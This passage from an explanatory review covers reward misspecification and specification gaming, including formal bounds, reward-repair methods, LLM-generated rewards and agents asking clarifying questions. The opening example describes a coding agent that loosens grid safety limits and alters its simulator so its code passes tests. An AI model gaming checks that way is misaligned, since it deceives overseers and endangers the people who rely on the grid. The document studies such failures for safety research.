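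In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could penalize either action after thinking of it, but there may be too many such failures to list in advance.

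### Which assumptions the result needs

The terabyte estimate for D depends on an extremely small reference value q, about 2 to the power of −16 trillion when the threshold is 0.5. The share of safe histories could realistically be that small, since nearly all possible strings of data are noise, but a designer can exclude noise with a short description. The theorem rules out such shortcuts by assuming that each outcome's reward is independent of the others.

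Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula is unchanged except that p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In a deterministic environment where a planner can reach either every outcome in a cell or none, p stays the same.

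The bound nearly disappears under the opposite assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The planner then has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of them, which reduces the requirement from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Broad goals may be closer to this case. For example, a convoy can leave a road network safely in many ways, and some remain available if one road closes.

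For the same reason, more power does not always raise the bound. A planner that could bring about any outcome would need only one safe target, so p would be 1 and the bound would be 2.3 bits. The information is needed because the designer does not know which outcomes the planner will be able to reach.

The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable. In practice, people install locks, guard rails and circuit breakers to make bad outcomes harder to reach.

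The theorem does not cover rules about actions, such as "never take the short road", or training a system to imitate people, because neither scores outcomes. Both methods give up some of the benefit of a capable planner, since a designer can reward an outcome, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it.

The designer must also finalize the stated reward before the planner learns about its environment. In the simple case above, a planner that could ask questions later would need to learn only about the group it was in, so the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest such continual learning as a remedy, though they have not yet proved when it would avoid a catastrophe.

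Finally, a wrong reward can be less harmful if we drop the assumption that the planner knows its environment. Suppose the escort planner believes that the risk of capture on the short road is 25%, when it is actually 10%. Under the stated reward, it values the short road at 30 and the long road at 36, so it takes the long road, as the supervisor would want. If engineers then correct the risk estimate but not the reward, the planner switches to the short road and the supervisor loses 48.

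A planner's ignorance of its environment is not a dependable safeguard, though. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies hackability to transition models, examining whether a planner's model ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. Such reversals are almost unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large range of policies. Restricting the planner to a finite set of policies usually guarantees that a harmless wrong reward exists, but it does not guarantee that a harmless wrong model does. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which any such reversal must be small.

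### Limiting optimisation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also prove that limited optimisation of an imperfect reward can beat doing nothing, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from a default distribution over policies, P₀, that uses no information about the user or the environment, and shift it towards policies with a high stated return:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) · exp(λ · V̂(π))

The constant λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the planner keeps its default behaviour, and at very high values it almost always picks the policy with the highest stated return. The theorem shows that if the default policies sometimes differ in their value to the user, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some combination of stated reward and positive pressure to do better than the default.

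The proof constructs such a reward by shrinking the intended reward and adding random noise. The noise is unrelated to the intended reward, so a slight increase in pressure favours better policies on average. More pressure eventually makes the planner choose policies mainly because the noise raised their reward, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

But the theorem does not guarantee that every wrong reward has a safe level of pressure. Suppose the escort vehicle starts by choosing at random among the short road, the long road and staying at home, which are worth −30, 18 and 0 to the supervisor, an average of −4. With the stated penalty of 100, a pressure of λ = 0.01 lowers the average to about −6.8, because even slight pressure makes the worst option more likely. Gentle optimisation is safer than strong optimisation here, but choosing at random is better than either.

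Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the same trade-off for language models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. They derive an exact formula for the intended reward lost by training on a flawed reward. If the flawed reward overrates an answer by N points and the penalty has weight w, training multiplies that answer's relative probability by an extra factor of exp(N/w).

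An answer overrated by one point therefore gains a factor of about 2.7 when w is 1 and about 22,000 when w is 0.1. According to the paper, the loss grows exponentially with the error and with 1/w. If rewards are bounded, the loss must eventually level off, because a model cannot do worse than always giving its worst answer.

Averaging several learned rewards helps when their errors differ. With n rewards, the effect of those errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not remove errors that all the rewards share, and shared errors are likely if engineers trained the rewards from the same original model.

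Experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that ordinary training is still a fairly weak optimiser. For two tasks, writing summaries and giving safe answers, they calculated the highest score possible at each distance from the original model. Three common training methods fell well short of it. A simple alternative, generating up to 10,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score, came close. Better training methods could therefore optimise the same flawed rewards much more strongly. The experiments measured only the score that each method was optimising, so they do not show how much intended reward would be gained or lost as a result.

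### Telling a mediocre outcome from a disastrous one

Regret is a poor measure of catastrophe because it compares a result only with the best one available. Taking the short road has a regret of 48 and leaves the supervisor worse off than if the vehicle had stayed at home. If the best road were worth 78 and the vehicle took one worth 30, the regret would also be 48, but she would be better off than if it had stayed.

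In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published in November 2026, Marklund and colleagues replace the best result with two other points of comparison. Baseline value, V∅, is what happens if nobody deploys the system. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

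In the escort problem, the baseline is 0 if the convoy would otherwise stay at home. If the orthogonal value were −1,000, the short road's −30 would be only 3% of the way from the baseline to that value, which is harmful but not catastrophic.

Formally, the orthogonal course of events is drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of the user's preferences, where "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has spent years building a city in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or empty air, but it is too short to describe a city or something the player would hate, such as a city of giant spiders. Orthogonal value is therefore much worse than the baseline but much better than what a malicious planner could achieve.

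They earlier used a version of primordial value for this purpose, as in the March paper, but now call it problematic because it depends on what a planner with an unrelated goal would actually do. The lower bound on information still follows from its assumptions, but treating a result below the threshold as a catastrophe requires a separate argument that pursuing an arbitrary goal would be disastrous.

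The new definition can also miss rare catastrophes, because it averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated grid, the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0 and the highest possible return is about 10. A design that achieved 10 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest would average 9. Because that is above the baseline, the design would not count as catastrophic to any degree, even though it would lose the baseline's entire value in 10% of cases.

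Part of that average is over what they call specification uncertainty. Before the escort supervisor has worked out her preferences, she may know that capture is very bad but not whether she would eventually set the penalty at 500 or 1,000. She might settle this by thinking more about it, but not by gathering more data about the roads. She can be uncertain about the transition model in the same way if she understands the roads well but hasn't yet turned that knowledge into a program. They use "empirical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the facts, such as how often the pursuer uses the short road.

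Specification uncertainty also explains the bits in the March theorem, which measure how much of her uncertainty about her own preferences the designer must resolve and then convey as instructions to the planner before it acts. The probabilities describe her uncertainty rather than the planner's because the planner's beliefs are part of the design that the definition is meant to evaluate.

### What would separate the claim from its rival

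A fair test would hold the task and the stated reward fixed and change one ability at a time. Researchers could give the same model more time to search for high-scoring plans and, separately, better information about what the user wants. If stronger planning makes a reward error worse, extra search should eventually lower the intended return. Under the rival claim, better information should prevent that fall, even when the model could still score higher by exploiting the error.

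Stronger models would also need harder tasks, so that honest success is equally difficult for strong and weak models. If strong models still exploited errors less often, that would be good evidence for the rival view. If the difference disappeared, results like those of *SpecBench* would mostly reflect how easy the tasks were for strong models.

Researchers would also need to keep training a strong model on the flawed reward after it has learned the task. A model may understand its user well at first but later learn to ignore that understanding if doing so earns a higher score. Measuring the intended return throughout training and comparing it with the result of not using the model would show whether the model levels off at a useful result or goes on to do harm.

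## Disputed point: can the error be found before the system acts?

Observed events can show that a transition model is wrong. Suppose the escort planner's model gives the short road a 2% risk of capture per trip, and the pursuer then catches the vehicle on 10 of its first 100 trips there. If the model were right, the chance of 10 or more captures would be about one in 30,000, so an engineer would have good reason to reject it.

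The same log contains no evidence about the capture penalty. Once the policy is fixed, a course of events h is equally likely whatever the supervisor wants, so P(h | π, r*) equals P(h | π), and Bayes' rule leaves every belief about the intended reward where it was:

P(r* | h, π) = P(r* | π) · P(h | π, r*) / P(h | π) = P(r* | π)

An engineer who thought there was an 80% chance that the supervisor meant a penalty of 100 should still think so after a million trips, real or simulated.

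To learn about the penalty, the engineer needs a signal that depends on what the supervisor wants, such as a complaint, a choice between two trips or an answer to a question. Simulation can help by giving the supervisor something to judge. The dispute is over how much the engineer can learn from these signals before the vehicle sets out.

### Trial and error

Engineers most often notice a specification error through their own reaction to what the system does. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

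The paper tests this practice on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty.

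Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one function, agents earned a total of about 94,000 over training at the lower discount factor and about 13,000 at the higher one. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The highest correlation was 0.25 across six pairings of four algorithms, tested on a smaller set of 107 functions.

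Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it works well only with the algorithm and settings that the engineer used. If someone later installs a different solver, the behaviour can change even though the reward is the same.

In an hour-long session, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed rewards for this task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy. Only 47% also worked when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had failed to specify a very simple task. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the adjacent-corner layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

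The participants' remarks suggest why so many rewards failed. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers in that order, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number seems sensible on its own, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink, repeatedly collecting 0.3, and never eat.

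The study covers a single toy task, and the experimenters told participants exactly how to measure success, an advantage most designers lack. The escort supervisor has no such measure. If she watched ten test trips on the short road, there would be a 35% chance that she saw no capture. Even if she saw one, she could not tell whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

### Repairing a reward with the user's preferences

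A user can also compare pairs of trips, and a program can use her choices to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the stated reward and learn a correction, g, to add to it:

r̂_new(s, a, s′) = r̂(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps. It trains a policy on the current reward, runs that policy alongside a reference policy, has the user choose the run she prefers in each pair, and fits g to all her answers so far. It models the probability that she prefers run 1 to run 2 as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is run 1's return minus run 2's.

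Many corrections could explain the same answers, so the program also penalises two kinds of change. The first is any change to the reward for pairs that the stated reward already ranked correctly. The second is any change to the reward of the preferred run in pairs that it ranked wrongly, so the program lowers the reward of the rejected run instead. This suits a common error, in which the stated reward overrates behaviour the designer did not foresee. Both penalties fade over time in case the error is of another kind.

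The paper proves that total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds would double the total regret and halve the average per round. The proof assumes that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, and it applies to a variant that selects the most informative pairs of policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could not compute those pairs in their larger simulations, so the version they tested lacks this guarantee.

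The reward-repair method was tested on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering a grid of tomatoes. By the last round, it had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, and it always did better than the reference policy. In the insulin task, however, training for longer on the repaired reward made the results worse. A program generated all the preferences from the intended reward, so the tests do not show how well the method works with a real user's judgements.

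The escort problem shows why the form of those judgements matters. Suppose the vehicle takes the short road, the reference policy takes the long one, and the supervisor compares one trip from each.

| Short-road trip | Long-road trip | Better under stated reward | Better under intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Exit | Short (80 to 40) | Short (80 to 40) |
| Exit | Capture | Short (80 to −160) | Short (80 to −1,060) |
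| Capture | Exit | Long (−120 to 40) | Long (−1,020 to 40) |
| Capture | Capture | Short (−120 to −160) | Short (−1,020 to −1,060) |

The two rewards rank every pair the same way, so her answers would not lead the program to correct the penalty, however many pairs she judged. She would have to compare whole batches, such as 100 trips on one road with 10 captures and 100 trips on the other with 2.

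Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a second result that does apply to the version they tested. Once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes the user judges each run by the quality of its decisions, ignoring luck. A supervisor who did so would prefer any long-road trip to any short-road trip, even one that ended in a quick escape, and her answers would expose the error at once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people judge complete runs this way.

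### Turning instructions into goals and rewards

Most users would rather describe a task than rank trips or choose numbers, and language models can now turn such descriptions into a form a planner can use. Some systems translate the instruction into a formal goal. Others, such as Eureka, have the model write several reward functions, train a policy on each, and have the model revise the best ones using statistics from the training.

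*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete. It notes that an instruction such as "collaborate efficiently" covers a sensible division of work, smooth handovers and recovery from failure, and that much of this is lost when an engineer reduces it to a few weighted terms. A language model trained on how people use the phrase may include things the engineer would forget. The user can also read and approve an objective written in plain words. The paper cites Eureka, whose rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

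They also concede that a model may write a reward that is plausible but wrong or unsafe, and that different models may turn the same sentence into very different rewards. For example, a language model that turns "get out quickly without being caught" into a reward has to choose a penalty for being caught, and the supervisor may approve the sentence without seeing that penalty.

Some mistakes in generated code are easy to catch. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports frequent syntax errors and references to nonexistent variables, and handles them by having the model write several candidates and discarding the invalid ones. Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing is harder to detect. Lee and colleagues note that Eureka's statistics cannot distinguish two failures that earn similar scores. In *medR* (2026), a reward written by GPT-5 for treating sepsis produced a policy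 that scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence, apparently because the policy relied on inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for recurring mistakes of this kind. In one task, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The paper's program flags a likely error when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, then prompts the language model to revise its code. On this task, success rose from 58.3% with a single attempt to 97.6% with revisions.

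The revised version had also received a list of common mistakes, which explains part of the gain. When both versions received the same guidance, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. The alarm was also sometimes false. In a small test on another task, removing the alarm raised success from 71% to 100%.

The check is possible only because the researchers measured success separately from the reward, by recording whether the agent reached the goal. A similar test for the escort vehicle could count how often it reaches an exit, but it does so in 90% of trips on the short road, so the reward with the wrong penalty would pass.

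Language models can also help when a user teaches by example. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. A standard learning program might learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The paper's system gives a language model the person's demonstrations alongside ordinary routes through the same scenes and asks what intention explains the difference. It then uses the answer to decide which new objects to treat like the old ones. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. The inferred intention is a sentence, so the user could correct it before the robot moved.

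### Where the meaning gets lost

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested how well six language models from 2025 translated goals into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Employees of a software company wrote 90 goals in everyday English, and more than half of the goals came from people who had no experience of PDDL and had not seen the planning models. Only 45 of the goals could be expressed in the planning models, and the correct response to the other 45 was to report that they could not be expressed. The language models handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, and only one of their 540 responses contained invalid syntax.

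The most common mistake was to write a formal goal for something the planning model could not represent. This happened in 18 of 270 attempts, while the models wrongly rejected an expressible goal in 9 of 270. The first mistake was much more common before the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express to the instructions. This mistake looks like a success. For example, a supervisor who asks for a smooth ride from a planner that records only positions might receive a valid goal about something else, which the planner would then report as achieved.

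In robots, the instruction may pass through several models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, studied four commercial robots in which a large language model interprets what a person says and a smaller component turns the result into movement. They compare what the user meant, what the large model understood and what the smaller component acted on, and find three ways for these to come apart:

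| What goes wrong | Large model | Smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | Takes a remark, such as the mention of a place, for a request to move | Carries out the request |
| Invented intent | Understands the remark but adds a goal the user never had | Carries out the added goal |
| Meaning lost between models | Understands the user correctly | Gives the large model's output a different meaning |

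The large model works with the full range of human language, but the smaller component has to match its output to a short list of built-in skills. The developers trained or built the two parts for different purposes.

These faults need different checks. If the robot told the user what it thought she wanted, she could correct a misread or invented intent. But that wouldn't help when the meaning is lost between models, because the large model's summary would be accurate and the error would come afterwards. To catch that error, someone has to compare the user's request with the action the robot is about to take. The same comparison is needed when a language model summarises the escort supervisor's wishes perfectly and then writes a penalty of 100.

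### Asking the user

An obvious remedy for an incomplete instruction is to ask the user about it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it empties her current account at once, and the bank charges her overdraft fees.

They built 500 planning problems of this kind, 100 in each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing planetary rovers. Each simulated user had two to six goals, some of which they removed from the robot's model of the task. They also added two to four false beliefs about the starting situation to the user's model, so that her plan was valid only under those beliefs. A language model was given her plan, the user's and robot's models of the task, and the robot's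 incomplete goals, and had to list all her goals. This applies Mechergui and Sreedharan's idea that a user's expectations reveal goals she did not state.

In the first experiment, the models had to answer in one step, and none asked a question. This is weak evidence about whether they tend to ask, since the prompt instructed them to name the goals and did not invite questions. Qwen3.5-27B did best, finding 75% of the hidden goals in the Rovers domain. It identified the hidden goals exactly, with none missing and none added, in 56% of the problems in that domain.

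In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goals, played the user and answered their questions. The next table gives the share of hidden goals found with the same prompt, before and after the answers were added.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
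| Blocksworld | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Gemma, initially the weaker model, improved in every domain. In Blocksworld, the share of problems in which it found exactly the hidden goals rose from 18% to 55%. Qwen got worse in four of the five domains. After the models received the answers, the share of responses that contained a goal the user did not have also rose, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented goal can be as harmful as a missing one. If the escort planner wrongly inferred that the convoy had to pass a certain junction, it might choose a more dangerous route.

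The simulated user may explain part of both the gains and the losses. It sometimes listed every goal, leaving the model nothing to infer, and sometimes made false statements, for instance that the robot's list of goals was already complete. Many problems also exceeded the time or memory limits, so the two experiments did not always cover the same ones. All the models were fairly small and had publicly available weights.

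Tests show that some stronger models ask without being told to. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models worked on incomplete office tasks with a tool for contacting the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

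Whether they ask about the right things is another matter. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as which files an agent may read. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with four different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The full experiment had 20,160 runs, and these are some of the average results:

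| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if the user had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. The last column is an estimate that replaces each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the complete version of the task.

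An agent that doesn't know the goal usually gets stuck, which alerts the user, and sometimes it asks. An agent that is missing only a constraint has little reason to ask, and it finishes the work as often as when the constraint is given. The small gain in the last row suggests that agents asked in roughly one run in twenty. The 4.7% shows that finished work doesn't mean the instruction was complete. It doesn't measure disobedience, because nobody gave the agents the rule. Similarly, if the escort supervisor forgets to say that the convoy must avoid a certain road, she can't tell from a completed trip that she left it out.

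The harness also affects how often agents ask for clarification. With one of the four harnesses, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the others. A low rate of questions may therefore be due to the surrounding software as much as to the model.

More questions are not always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. Its specially trained model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that simply telling models to ask made them question everything or ask vaguely. They train a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

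Gain = log P(correct answer | request, reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

If a user's reply to a model's question raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is 0. Training on this gain can teach a model to ask good questions about familiar kinds of omission. But the training data must include the correct answer, so the model gets no direct practice with omissions the trainers did not think of.

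The system also has to use what the user tells it. According to *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), leading models do worse when a user clarifies, rejects or revises a request over several turns than when the user gives the same information all at once.

The escort planner can calculate that it should ask whether a capture is worse than 400 steps of delay, because its reward already has a term for capture. It can't do the same for a forbidden road that nobody has mentioned, so it would have to ask a more open question, such as whether there is anywhere the convoy must not go.

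### What a confidence score for intent would have to measure

Israelsen and colleagues did not calculate the factor for alignment with user intent. A usable score needs a target that someone can check. The probability that the supervisor would choose the planner's plan over the alternatives, if she saw the likely consequences of each, is a better target than the probability that the capture penalty is exactly right, because many penalties lead to the same plan and she may have no exact figure in mind. The accuracy of the forecast needs a separate score, because with a stated penalty of 401 the planner picks the right road but predicts the wrong expected return.

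The score would also have to use information from the user, because the planner's own calculations are the same whether a supervisor who writes 100 means 100 or 1,000. If 70% of the supervisors who write 100 would choose the short road, a score of 0.7 is right on average. But the planner can learn which kind of supervisor it has only from an answer, a correction or some other signal.

To test such a score, researchers could record it before the vehicle leaves and ask the supervisor for her judgement later. They should show her what happens in 100 trips on each road and ask which road she would have chosen. If they asked only whether she was happy with the trip, a vehicle that always took the short road might get a yes 90% of the time, because 90% of its trips end in a quick exit.

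The Brier score, which researchers already use to check predictions of events such as capture, could then measure how well the planner predicted her choice. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of supervisors approve of the plan. A planner that always reported 0.6 would score 0.24. A planner that reported 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest would score 0.15 if those were the true approval rates in each group. Both planners predict the average approval rate correctly, but only the second helps a supervisor decide whether to check the plan more closely.

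The method of *AM-Bench* suggests a further test, in which researchers would give the planner complete and incomplete versions of the same task and check whether its confidence falls when a constraint is missing. A score that only predicted whether the planner would finish the task would hardly change, since the agents in *AM-Bench* finished about 77% of tasks in both versions.

Later judgements are imperfect evidence too. Some supervisors may change their minds from one week to the next, so researchers should give some of them the same choice twice. If a fifth of them reverse their answers without learning anything new, even an excellent score will often seem wrong. Supervisors who compare only captures and travel times also cannot tell that the VIP was thrown about on rough ground. To find such omissions, researchers would have to let people watch or ride along on test trips and ask them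 an open question about what bothered them.
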